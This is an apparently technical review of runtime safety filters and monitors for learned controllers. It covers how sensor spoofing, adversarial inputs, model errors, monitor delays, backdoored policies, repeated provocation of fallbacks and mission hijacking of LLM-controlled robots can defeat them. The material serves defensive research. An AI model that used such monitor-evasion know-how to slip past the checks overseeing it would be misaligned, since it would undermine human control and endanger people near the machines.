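The box can extend past the edge of the recoverable set, and then there may be no command that makes every state in the box safe. But the filter only has to keep the true state recoverable, and because that state was recoverable at the start of the period, some steering angle will do so. If steering further right is safer for every state in the part of the box near the edge, the sharpest right turn works at least as well as that angle. The filter can therefore issue that turn without knowing which state is the true one.

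This argument holds only if, near the edge, the same steering direction is safer for all the states concerned, and the box is too small to reach two edges that require opposite commands. Engineers can check the steering direction before deployment, but they can check the size of the box only during operation, because it depends on the image.

In the taxiing test, the aircraft had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. An attack with a budget of 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but GUARDIAN kept the aircraft within the limit under the same attack. Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, the box extended past the edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, 12 degrees. Each step took 0.032 s to compute, about a third of the control period.

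Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the boxes, and all of them stayed on the runway. These trajectories represent different places the aircraft could have been during a single attack, so they support the theorem but don't test other ways of choosing the pixels.

A second test shows why the error limit should depend on the machine's position. A vehicle in a 10-metre square estimated its position from measured distances to four landmarks, and the attacker could alter each measurement by up to 0.05. The attack pulled the estimate towards the centre of the vehicle's circular route, so the vehicle drifted outwards.

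An ordinary reachability filter did not keep the vehicle safe, but GUARDIAN kept it safe in all 20 sample runs for each of two landmark layouts. In one layout, most of the landmarks lay along a diagonal, so the distances to them gave little information about movement across it. The attack caused larger errors in that layout, and GUARDIAN used larger boxes and made corrections earlier. Each step took only 0.0042 s because the network was smaller.

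Rober and colleagues then compared GUARDIAN with the barrier methods on a plant whose single state variable had to stay between −1 and 1. The sensor was far more vulnerable near the lower limit, where an error of 0.1 in its reading shifted the estimate by about 0.4, compared with about 0.02 near the upper limit.

GUARDIAN intervened near the lower edge but let the estimated state reach its target near the upper one. The robust barrier filter assumed the maximum error everywhere, so it was equally cautious at both edges. An adaptive version was less cautious but left the safe set at the lower edge. The measurement-robust filter stayed safe but was more restrictive than GUARDIAN, even with the same error limits, and its optimisation failed when the budget rose to 0.2. The test used a single small plant with a very uneven sensor, which favours a method that recalculates its limits in every period.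 Rober and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods were not designed to resist attacks.

GUARDIAN's proof covers plants that have one command or divide into parts with one command each. The landmark vehicle divides into two halves, each with one command and two state variables. Many machines do not divide this way and have too many state variables for the designer to compute V.

The designer must also know the budget. If the attacker exceeds it, the true state may lie outside the box, and the filter may pass an unsafe command without warning. A printed patch can turn a black pixel white, so to allow for a patch anywhere in the image, the budget would have to cover the full brightness range of every pixel. The box would then probably be too large to be useful.

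### When no single command is safe

A limit on the error isn't enough if different possible states require opposite commands. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives the example of a plant whose state x changes at the rate x + u and must stay between −1 and 1. Without control (u = 0), x drifts further from zero on whichever side it starts.

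With h = 1 − x² and α = 1, the barrier condition is

1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0.

Suppose the state estimate is 0, in the middle of the safe set, but can be wrong by up to 0.7. The command u must be −0.34 or lower if the true state is 0.7, and at least 0.34 if it is −0.7, so no command is safe in both cases. If the estimate could be wrong by only about 0.57, the filter could leave u at 0.

A filter that accounts for only the current period can steer the plant into a state where no valid command exists. This happened from several starting points in a simulated plant with two state variables, each uncertain by 0.5, even though the filter chose a valid command whenever one existed.

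Nanayakkara and colleagues add a further barrier that keeps the plant in states where one direction of command always raises h. A strong enough command in that direction is then safe for every possible state. The new barrier may need another barrier to keep it enforceable, and so on, so they call the method recursive. A drone could apply the same idea by always keeping to the left of an obstacle, so that steering left is correct wherever the obstacle is, but it would give up the space on the other side. The proof also assumes a single command of unlimited strength, and a real actuator might not push hard enough.

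### Limiting the number of false sensors

The *Secure Safety Filter* design assumes that at most q measurements are false and that the others contain only limited noise. It allows the false measurements to be wrong by any amount, because a false satellite signal can shift a measured position by kilometres, which would make any limit on the size of the error useless.

The filter finds the possible states from one group of measurements at a time, as Tan and colleagues did in 2024, but it also allows for noise. It discards a group if even the best-fitting state leaves a larger error than noise could explain, and it adds a margin around the remaining states. It then chooses the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition for all of these states. Tan and colleagues also proved that, without noise, the number of states to consider is finite if the plant stays observable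 after any q of its sensors are removed.

The test drone had two position readings and two velocity readings for each horizontal direction, eight in all, and the filter allowed for one false reading. Drone flight is nonlinear, but because the PX4 autopilot already controls tilt and thrust, the filter needed only a simple linear model of how quickly the drone follows a velocity command.

The drone flew between the corners of a square and had to stay inside it. The boundary was 6 metres from the centre in each direction in simulation and 3 metres in the experiment with a real drone. The attacker altered one position reading. At first, the drone had only an ordinary safety filter.

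| Attack on one position reading | Simulation | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with a constant | 2 m: left the area | 2.5 m: left the area |
| Random noise added | Standard deviation 0.5 m: stayed inside | Standard deviation 0.75 m: stayed inside |
| Multiplied by a constant | 0.2: left the area | 0.25: left the area |
| Shifted by a constant | 0.5 m: stayed inside | 1.5 m: left the area |

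The ordinary filter failed with the multiplied reading because a simulated drone 6 metres from the centre appeared to be only 1.2 metres away, with plenty of room left. When the experimenters turned on the secure filter during the flight, the drone returned to the area and resumed its route. With the shifted reading, the real drone kept further from one edge than necessary, because the filter had to account for both the true and the false position.

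These experiments did not test independent sensors. The real drone carried two flight controllers with separate sensors, but the second set of readings in the experiment was an exact copy of the first. The attacker altered one copy in software, whereas an attack on the original sensor would have falsified both sets of readings. Two separate sensors would also disagree slightly without an attack, which would make a small false shift harder to detect.

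With just two position readings per direction, the filter's guarantee holds only while a single command is safe for every possible state. The paper describes this condition as hard to verify in general. When no such command existed, the software told the drone to stop moving. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a hovering drone in an enclosed area, but a fixed-wing aircraft could not use it.

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) extend the method to nonlinear plants in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*. They prove that a safe command always exists if the plant remains observable after losing any 2q sensors. If observability is guaranteed only up to the loss of any q sensors, safety again depends on finding a command that is safe for every possible state.

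The simulated vehicle had five sensors, two of which sent false readings, and had to stay within 3 metres of a centre line. The attacker invented a trajectory with a slightly different starting direction and sent the position readings that would have matched it. The remote controller received readings that showed the vehicle following its planned path, while the real vehicle moved more than 3 metres from the line. With all five sensors and the secure filter, the vehicle stayed within the limit.

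Any three of the five sensors were enough to determine the vehicle's state, except when it stood still or moved exactly parallel to one of the axes. The first exception matters in practice because stopping is a common fallback, and a vehicle that stops for safety may lose the information it needs to start again.

A filter can also try to identify the attacked sensors. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack and disables the likely ones. When the estimates are uncertain, the system issues a test command chosen so that the expected readings differ depending on which sensors are under attack. This can be less cautious than planning for every possible state, but if the probabilities are wrong, the system may disable a working sensor and keep an attacked one.

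### Correcting what the policy observes

All these filters change the command. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, asked whether changing what the policy observes would be better. They simulated about 65 small delivery aircraft per episode on crossing and merging routes. Each aircraft broadcast its position, and once a second a learned policy told it to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. They counted a near collision whenever two aircraft came within 100 metres of each other.

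Attack severity ranged from 0 to 1. At full severity, the attacker could shift each position coordinate by up to 60 metres and each speed by up to 2 m/s, and chose errors that made dangerous encounters look safe. Both filters in the study calculate the most dangerous situation consistent with the broadcasts, in which the aircraft are closer together and approaching faster than reported. The action filter checks the policy's command against a barrier condition in this situation. The observation filter feeds this situation to the policy as if it were real and executes whatever command the policy outputs.

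The observation filter, designed for a severity of 0.7, moves each aircraft in a pair up to 42 metres towards the other, which can shorten the apparent distance by 84 metres. Across all severities, it reduced near collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode. At full severity, above its design level, they fell from 0.67 to 0.08. When positions were accurate, however, near collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 because the policy reacted to conflicts that did not exist. The exact size of this increase is uncertain, since it amounts to a rise from about two near collisions to eight in 100 episodes per setting.

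A filter designed for a severity of 0.1 gave little protection once the true severity reached 0.25. When the positions were accurate, a filter designed for a severity of 1.0 caused more near collisions than using no filter.

The action filter made no measurable difference, even though it used the same worst-case situation. When designed for full severity, it overrode nearly every command under mild attacks without making the aircraft safer. Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the overrides, based on a barrier condition that extends only one second ahead, disrupted the policy's learned way of resolving conflicts over many steps.

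The result is weaker evidence against action filters in general. This filter had only three commands to choose from, and its hand-designed barrier function combined distance and closing speed without calculating whether the aircraft could still avoid each other. The aircraft could not stop, because their minimum speed was 7.5 m/s. Zongo and Wei cite other work in which engineers trained the policy and the barrier function together, with better results.

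Observation filtering makes safety depend on the policy again. A backdoored policy could receive the corrected positions and still accelerate into another aircraft. Even a policy without a backdoor has not been proven to respond well to the worst case. The method also assumes accurate headings, and an attacker who could falsify them might make a head-on encounter look like a crossing.

Training can address the same threat before deployment. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a separation policy against an attacker who corrupted its observations with a set probability. In simulation, collision rates stayed near zero at corruption probabilities up to 35%. Zongo and Wei expect this kind of training and their filter to complement each other, but they tested the filter only on a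 policy trained with accurate positions.

### Choosing what to assume about the attacker

| Design | Assumption about the attack | Guarantee | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust barrier filter | The estimation error stays below a known limit | The plant stays in the safe set, if a suitable barrier function exists | The filter may approve an unsafe command |
| Robust barrier filter | None needed for the design, but the size of the error determines the guarantee | The original safe set for small errors, an enlarged one for larger errors | The plant may leave the original safe set, by an amount that grows with the error |
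| GUARDIAN | Each input changes by no more than a known budget | The plant stays in the recoverable set, if the box is small enough | The true state may lie outside the box, without warning |
| Recursive barriers | A known set always contains the true state | A safe command always exists within a smaller region, if the actuators are strong enough | The chosen command may be wrong for the true state |
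| Secure safety filter | At most q measurements are false, by any amount | The plant stays in the safe set while a command exists that suits every possible state | The filter may discard the true state and trust a false one |
| Observation filter | Position and speed errors stay below an assumed limit, and headings are accurate | None | Too low a limit gives little protection, and too high a limit causes false alarms |

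The reasonable assumption depends on how the attacker reaches the sensors. A limit on the size of the errors suits small changes to an image, while a limit on the number of false readings suits an attacker who can take over one sensor completely. The limit on number has to allow for every reading that a single attack can falsify. The guarantee for the test drone covered one false reading out of eight, but a single transmitter could deceive both of the drone's satellite receivers. A false signal would normally change both horizontal coordinates from each receiver, so one attack could falsify four readings. A second receiver of the same kind protects against a hardware fault or an attack on one data cable, but protection against a false signal requires a sensor that measures position in another way.

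## Wrong models, late switches and learned monitors

Accurate sensors don't help a monitor that has the wrong model of the plant. Suppose the vehicle's range reading is correct, but the road is wet and allows only 5 m/s² of braking, while the monitor still assumes 8. At 20 m/s, with the policy proposing full acceleration, the monitor switches to the fallback at a gap of 27.77 metres, as it would on a dry road. Stopping now takes 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at

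√(20² − 2 × 5 × 27.77) ≈ 11 m/s

(40 km/h). A monitor that knew the true braking rate would have switched at 43.2 metres.

This breaks premise 3, which covers the model and the fallback controller. The premise can also fail because the fallback acts too late or is too weak, or because the monitor is a trained network that misjudges which states are recoverable.

### Less grip than the model assumes

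Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured the effect of using a wrong grip value. Grip means the friction coefficient, the largest horizontal force the tyres can exert as a fraction of the vehicle's weight. Braking at 8 m/s² needs a coefficient of about 0.82 and braking at 5 m/s² needs 0.51, so the error in the wet-road example above is about 0.31.

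Their filter works like a reachability filter, except that a neural network approximates the value function V and takes the assumed grip as an input. In simulation, a car had to keep its centre of gravity between the edges of a track while a deliberately badly tuned driving program gave commands that exceeded the tyres' grip. The car left the track in every run without the filter and in none with the filter and the correct grip value. Errors of about 0.10 in that value were harmless. When the true grip was 0.92, the car left the track in 40% of runs if the assumed value was 0.20 too low and in 43% if it was 0.20 too high. With an error of 0.30, it left in roughly 90% of runs.

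Assuming low grip was therefore not a safe choice. A vehicle that only has to stop will just stop early if it assumes too little grip, but on a track, the filter's overcautious commands could themselves take the car over the edge. Overestimating grip was still worse on slippery surfaces. With a true grip of 0.72, overestimating it by 0.20 caused failures in 73% of runs, compared with 17% when it was underestimated by the same amount.

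The filter also ran on a full-size electric car at up to 20.8 m/s, with a professional driver trying to leave the track. The car stayed within the limits in every session, even when the filter used grip values between 0.80 and 1.00 on a surface with a grip of 0.92. In the simulation, failures began at 0.72 and 1.12, which were not tested on the real car. All the sessions were on dry pavement.

A model can also omit an effect. Jäger and colleagues designed their fallback controllers with a purely geometric model of a delivery robot, which had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The switching condition looks one control period ahead. In a simulation with the same geometric model, this kept the robot within that limit in all 4,000 runs, even though the experimenters reversed the untrusted controller's turning command for three seconds. The same look-ahead failed badly on the real robot, which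 has wheel slip and actuator lag. The table adds up the results for three circular paths and three choices of fallback.

| Look-ahead on the real robot | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

Jäger and colleagues found the longer look-ahead by trial and error, so the safety margin it provides is unproven. There were no violations in 70 interventions, but the failure rate could still be about 4% per intervention.

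A barrier filter can include a margin for model error directly. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the condition

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state),

where c is the margin and γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If the real h never falls short of its predicted value by more than c, it stays at or above zero as long as some command satisfies the condition.

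The monitor's h is gap − v²/16, which should stay constant under full braking. On the wet road, the brakes are weaker and h falls by 0.74 metres in the first 0.1 s, so the designer might set c at 0.75. If γ is 0.1, no command satisfies the condition once h is below 7.5 metres, because even full braking is only predicted to keep h constant. The margin helps by making the filter brake earlier, but the guarantee lapses before the vehicle has stopped. With an error this large, the designer needs to recalculate the recoverable set.

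### Time lost before the fallback acts

Suppose the road is dry again, but the brakes respond 0.3 s after the command and the vehicle keeps accelerating in the meantime. If the monitor allows one more period of full acceleration, the vehicle will accelerate for a total of 0.4 s. It covers 8.24 metres in that time and reaches 21.2 m/s, from which it needs another 28.09 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at about 36.3 metres. If it doesn't account for the delay and switches at 27.77 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 9.5 m/s. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds almost 3 metres to the required gap. On the wet road, the same 0.3 s delay would raise the required gap to 53.2 metres, nearly twice the 27.77 metres used by the monitor.

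Even a fallback that responds instantly can come too late if the monitor checks only at intervals. An ordinary reachability filter hands over control when V reaches zero, which is early enough only if it checks the plant continuously. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, tested this on a simulated robot that drove at 0.3 m/s among four obstacles, which its own controller did not take into account. The filter had an exact model and a perfect state estimate, but the robot received new commands only every 0.1 to 0.4 s. Depending on the interval, the ordinary filter kept 5 to 11 runs in 100 safe.

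Borquez's remedy is to switch one period earlier. The filter takes over in any state from which some command, combined with some allowed disturbance, could make the robot unrecoverable before the next check. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 89. The proof shows that the robot cannot cross this added region within a single period, so the filter can always take over before the robot becomes unrecoverable. The proof also assumes that the fallback controller can correct its command continuously, but the simulated fallback had to hold each command for a whole period, which probably explains some of the remaining failures.

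If the policy proposes only to hold the vehicle's speed at 20 m/s, a Simplex monitor would not switch until 27 metres, but this rule still gives a threshold of 27.77 metres.

Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* that analyses of barrier filters usually assume an instant solution, although a command can become unsafe while the computer is still calculating it. Their filter for linear plants starts each calculation early enough to leave a sufficient margin until the new command takes effect at a fixed time. In simulation, it kept a spacecraft safe on its final approach with fewer calculations than a filter that ran at regular intervals and allowed for the same delay.

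Smoothing a noisy signal adds a less obvious delay. If the monitor averages the range readings from the last 0.6 s, the result is the gap as it was about 0.3 s ago. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the gap looks 6 metres too long. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) proves that such a lag can make a safety controller intervene too late, and that no controller with that lag can guarantee that the plant stays exactly within the original boundary. Engineers who smooth readings to resist small attacks therefore have to widen the monitor's margin to allow for the lag.

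### Enough control to undo the damage

A fallback controller needs control authority, which means enough force in the right direction to undo what the policy and any disturbances have done. The scalar plant shows how much is enough. Let its next state be

x′ = 1.1x + u + w,

where the command u cannot exceed 1 in size and the disturbance w cannot exceed some limit. Left alone, the deviation grows by a tenth of x at each step, so the fallback can hold it only if a tenth of x is no more than 1 minus the largest disturbance. Without disturbances, it can hold deviations of up to 10. With disturbances of up to 0.4, the limit falls to 6, and as they approach 1, the recoverable set disappears.

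On the full-size car, Sahin and colleagues found that the filter changed 84% of the hostile driver's commands. When it intervened near the edge of the recoverable set, it steered in the same direction as the driver only 12% to 37% of the time. In practice, a filter may therefore need the authority to reverse the driver's steering, since one that could only weaken it would probably have let the car leave the track.

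Actuators also take time to reverse. The modelled steering can turn the wheels by at most 0.6 radians per second, so moving them from one extreme to the other takes almost 1.8 s. A hostile policy could exploit this delay by turning the wheels fully the wrong way just before the fallback took over. Sahin and colleagues' filter can account for the delay because its model includes the steering angle in the state and limits how fast it can change. A model in which the wheels turn instantly would overestimate what the fallback can do.

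### How an attacker makes the errors matter

An attacker who can act on the plant may exceed the limits in the model, for example by pouring oil on the road or pushing harder than the designer expected. Suppose the monitor of the scalar plant allows for disturbances of up to 0.4 and lets the policy take the state up to 6. If the attacker applies a constant push of 0.6, the fallback at full strength still moves the state from 6 to 6.6 − 1 + 0.6 = 6.2. The deviation keeps growing, even though the monitor switched at the point set by its model.

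An attacker who controls only the policy's software can try to delay the monitor or the fallback by overloading hardware that the policy shares with them, and can wait to do so until the vehicle is close to the switching point. The delivery robot's monitor always met its deadline, but its slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average one. Jäger and colleagues say the difference needs further investigation. An attacker who knew the cause might be able to use it to delay the monitor.

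An attacker can also do damage using only commands that the monitor accepts, by steering the plant into states where the model is least accurate. On the full-size car, the measured acceleration differed from the model's prediction by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions, and the model overestimated the car's acceleration over much of the operating range. Such an error might seldom occur near the edge of the track in normal driving, but a hostile policy could cause it there.

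The delivery robot had a similar weakness. With a look-ahead of ten periods, all three violations occurred when the monitor could choose between two fallback controllers, and Jäger and colleagues traced them to switches directly to the faster one. A policy that learned which states led to this choice could try to reach those states. A low average model error therefore gives little protection, and the monitor needs an upper limit on the error that holds in every state the policy can reach.

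### Detectors trained on attacks

Some plants are too complicated for engineers to write down a usable model. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, trained both the monitor and the fallback from simulated runs, treating the policy and the plant as black boxes. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They recorded runs in which the original policy stayed safe.
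2. Near the recorded states, they searched for adversarial states, from which the same policy would go on to violate a safety requirement. The search minimised the smallest safety margin over the run, which is the quantity J that defines a successful attack.
3. They trained a classifier, the detector, to tell the states in unsafe runs from those in safe ones.
4. They trained an auxiliary policy by reinforcement learning. It earned a reward whenever the detector judged the state safe, and a further reward for a larger safety margin.

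At each step of operation, the detector checks the state and selects either the original or the auxiliary policy to issue the command. As in the microgrid attack, the plant really is in the adversarial state, perhaps because of a bump in the ground or turbulence, so the detector receives true readings.

The search used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the runs already tried and uses it to choose the next one. For each recorded state, it tried 10 random changes and then 30 chosen by the model. Xiong and colleagues tested 20 policies, including one for a simulated F-16 that starts in a steep dive at about 3,300 to 3,600 feet. The table shows four of the results.

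| Plant | Unsafe runs, random search | Unsafe runs, optimised search | Attacks the defence stopped | Reduction in unsafe states when attacking the defended system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Four-legged robot (weakest defence) | 0.17% | 1.26% | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Humanoid robot | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Platoon of eight vehicles | 0.72% | 4.13% | 100% | 100% |

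By definition, every adversarial state leads to a violation without the defence. With it, 3.6% of the attacks on the F-16 still succeeded, as did 17.4% of those on the weakest robot policy. Xiong and colleagues give no separate accuracy for the detector, so a successful attack could mean either that the detector missed a dangerous state or that the auxiliary policy could not recover from one. The defence changed the policies' average reward by only about 6%.

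The last column matters most for security. The defence stopped 92% of the attacks on the original humanoid policy, but when Xiong and colleagues attacked the defended humanoid, they found only 23% fewer unsafe states than in the original. An attacker who adapts to the defence would therefore still have most of those opportunities. The F-16 did much better on this test, although the attacker used the same general search method that produced the detector's training data.

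Xiong and colleagues say that their method has no guarantees. Some adversarial states may be unrecoverable whatever the controller does, as when a robot has too much forward momentum to avoid falling. The detector was trained only on attacks that the search found, so it may be wrong about others. The auxiliary policy was also trained by reinforcement learning, and there is no proof that it works.

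Making the detector more cautious did not reliably help. Too many interventions made the system less safe on the humanoid, on a one-legged hopping robot and on several simpler plants. The auxiliary policy had learned to bring the plant back to states the original policy could handle, but not to keep it safe indefinitely, as a Simplex fallback must by definition.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) later found the same effect when testing five learned reachability filters separately. The system violated safety in 46% of trials without a filter and in 2% to 22% with one, depending on the filter. The most cautious filter, which used its learned fallback too often, performed worst.

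The same study uses conformal prediction, which measures a filter's errors on trial runs and sets the filter's threshold to keep the error rate below a chosen level. The guarantee is statistical and applies to new runs that resemble the trial runs, but an attacker can deliberately produce runs that don't. A learned detector also gives the attacker a second network to exploit. The attacker can use the same methods that find weaknesses in the policy to search for a state that the detector accepts and in which the policy acts dangerously. By the theorem of Wan and colleagues, a single such mistake is enough for a policy that can find it.

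### Learned certificates with a proof

The best answer to this objection is to keep the learned monitor but prove it correct before use. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a small network V whose sign marks the recoverable states. In their convention, V is zero or negative in those states. A verification program then has to establish two facts about every state in the operating range:

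- If V is zero or negative, the state is safe.
- If V is zero or negative, it is still zero or negative one step later under the fallback controller.

Together, these facts make the marked states a recoverable set, and the usual induction applies. If the program finds a state that breaks either condition, it adds that state to the training data and continues training. Because each verification can be slow, Clement and colleagues first use a faster random search to find whole regions of errors and retrain the network on samples from them. The final proof does not depend on this search.

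They obtained verified certificates for plants with two to six state variables, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

| Plant | State variables | Share of recoverable states covered | Time to train and verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 2 minutes |
| Wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 95% | 21 minutes |
| Model racing car | 4 | 62% | 29 minutes |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45% | 33 minutes |
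| Three-jointed robot arm | 6 | 70% | 29 minutes |

An earlier method failed to produce a certificate for the racing car within its 150-minute limit. A certificate that covers only part of the recoverable set reduces availability but not safety. Scale is the larger obstacle. The F-16 model has 16 state variables, and the value network on the full-size car, which handles eight state variables and the shape of the track, has no such certificate.

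Verifying a certificate eliminates the detector's mistakes, but errors in the plant model remain. The verification program checks a second neural network that imitates the plant under fallback control, and the guarantee holds only if the imitation is exact throughout the marked set. Clement and colleagues suggest that a margin could absorb small differences. A certificate verified for 8 m/s² of braking would be as wrong on the wet road as the formula it replaced.

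In a more realistic simulation, the racing car's steering responded 0.11 s late. To allow for this, the filter predicted the car's state at the end of the delay and checked the command from that state. Over five runs with randomly placed obstacles, the car collided five times under its ordinary controller, four times under the fallback controller alone and never with the filter. The filter intervened 58% of the time on average. A physical model car with the same certificate also avoided six obstacles on an unfamiliar track.

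The four collisions under the fallback show how narrow the proof is. It covers only runs that start in a certified state, and it assumes that the free space on either side of the car stays constant, but that space changes as the car approaches an obstacle. In the simulation, the filter also braked whenever the predicted state lay outside the certified set. This emergency braking was not part of the proof and may have prevented further collisions.

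## Harm that an attacked policy can do inside the safe set

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s on an open road, with a car 15 metres behind it, and a compromised policy commands full braking. The monitor allows this in every state, because the fallback controller would do the same. If the driver behind takes 1 s to react, the vehicle has slowed to 12 m/s by then and is 11 metres ahead. Even if the car then brakes equally hard, it keeps closing at 8 m/s and hits the vehicle 1.4 s later.

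The sensors, the model and the fallback controller were sound, so premises 1 to 3 held. But premise 4 was false, because the safe set required only a gap to the obstacle ahead and left out the people behind.

### Damage within the limits

The same policy can do slower damage on an empty road. If it repeatedly accelerates from 15 to 20 m/s at 3 m/s² and then brakes back to 15 m/s at 8 m/s², each cycle takes about 2.3 s. In a 1,500-kilogram vehicle with friction brakes, each cycle turns 131 kilojoules into heat. That averages 57 kilowatts, roughly ten times the power such a vehicle needs to hold a steady speed. Overheated brakes are weaker, so the fallback controller may no longer reach 8 m/s² when it has to stop the vehicle. Damage done inside the safe set can therefore make premise 3 false later.

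Similar attacks are possible on a power system. Damare and colleagues' microgrid allowed voltage deviations of up to 3%. Suppose a compromised policy alternates every minute between holding the voltage 2% too high and 2% too low. A transformer further along the network corrects lasting deviations by switching between connections on its winding, which wears the contacts. If it switches once a minute and a normal day requires 20 switches, one day of the attack causes 1,440 switches, or 72 days' wear. The designer could limit how often the voltage may alternate between high and low, but the policy could then hold it 2% high all day, which raises the power drawn by a simple resistive load by 4%.

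*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes comparable harm in factories. A compromised robot can lose precision, overload its actuators or damage workpieces while its high-level logic looks normal. The survey also cites ransomware that targets a robot's control instead of its data, and an attack that falsifies the factory's monitoring data while the robot misbehaves.

### A safe trip to the wrong place

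A robot that carries a parcel to the wrong address may never come near an obstacle. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by large language models, calls this safety-compliant mission hijacking: the safety check accepts the plan, but at least one action lies outside the authorised mission. To measure it, the paper compares each action with the mission field by field. The fields include the type of action, the object, the starting and destination regions, and the source of the instruction. If dⱼ is 1 when field j violates the mission and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that field's importance, the action's deviation is

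D = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

If an action has six equally important fields and only the destination is wrong, its deviation D is 1/6, or about 0.17. A plan's deviation is that of its worst action, because one wrong delivery is enough to fail the mission. Averaging over 20 actions would give only 0.008. A monitor could reject every plan whose deviation is above zero, provided it has a trustworthy copy of the mission. The measure suits plans made of named objects and places but is of little use for a steering angle or a voltage.

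Listing everyone a specification should protect is harder. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes (Chen, 2026). California had already banned them from its freeways. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes one that tried to pass a rolling road block, in which police cars weave across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan considers the robotaxis good at avoiding collisions, but notes that police or construction workers further ahead may believe the road is closed. These incidents were caused by design faults, but an attacker could deliberately make a policy do the same, and a safe set based on distances to visible objects would allow it.

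### Requiring progress as well as safety

Designers can close some of these gaps with a liveness requirement, meaning that something must happen, such as the plant reaching a charger within a minute. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) shows how to calculate which commands still allow the plant to reach its target in time, and a filter restricts the policy to those commands.

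Suppose the vehicle is 600 metres from a charger, has a top speed of 20 m/s and must stop at the charger within 60 s. The fastest trip takes 34.6 s, so the policy can waste 25.4 s before the filter makes the vehicle leave. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) extends the idea to plants that must keep returning to the same place. The policy stays in control as long as a backup controller can still guarantee a return on time. Such a filter could contain the trojan that Younesi and colleagues built to stop a robot short of its charger.

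Enforcing a liveness requirement takes a more capable fallback controller, one that can complete the journey rather than only stop. If the fallback can do the whole task well, there is less reason to use a neural network. Anyone who blocks the road can also make the liveness requirement impossible to meet, so the filter must give priority to safety. The designer still has to think of each requirement in advance.

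### A policy that keeps provoking the monitor

Whenever a hostile policy regains control, it can drive the plant towards the edge of the recoverable set and propose an unsafe command, which triggers the fallback again. This requires no false sensor readings. The plant stays safe, but neither controller does the task, and the repeated switching strains the actuators.

The rule for returning control determines how fast this cycle can run. In one microgrid configuration, the fallback kept control for an average of 7 periods with a two-period look-ahead and 16 with a four-period one. If a hostile policy triggered a switch as soon as the look-ahead ran out, it would be in control for 2 of every 9 periods with the shorter look-ahead and 4 of every 20 with the longer one, about a fifth of the time in both cases. But at 3.2 milliseconds per period, the longer look-ahead would reduce switches to the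 fallback from about 35 a second to 16. An actual attack could change the 7-period and 16-period averages used here.

A look-ahead rule also assumes that the policy will behave as simulated, and an attacker can make that assumption wrong by falsifying the policy's input just after the switch. The distance rule on Phan and colleagues' rover avoids this weakness. It returns control to the policy only when the rover is too far from any obstacle to trigger another switch within the next four periods, even at top speed and whatever the policy does.

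A designer can also limit how often control returns to the policy. If the fallback keeps control for 1 s after every switch, a hostile policy can force nearly 3,600 switches an hour. If the wait starts at 1 s and doubles after each switch, the policy can force only 12 in the first hour. But someone who can provoke switches from outside then needs only those 12 to keep a healthy policy out of service for the rest of the hour. Long waits are therefore reasonable only if the plant can safely remain under the fallback controller.

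### When stopping is dangerous

That assumption is doubtful for a self-driving car. When the car cannot continue its trip, it enters what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by slowing down or stopping. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) analysed publicly documented incidents and found that stopped vehicles had obstructed traffic and interfered with emergency services.

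More than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan because of what police called a system malfunction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their vehicle was in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but a driver approaching a stopped vehicle may not be able to stop in time. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who reacts in 1 s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 86 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped vehicle until it is 60 metres away, the driver hits it at about 20 m/s.

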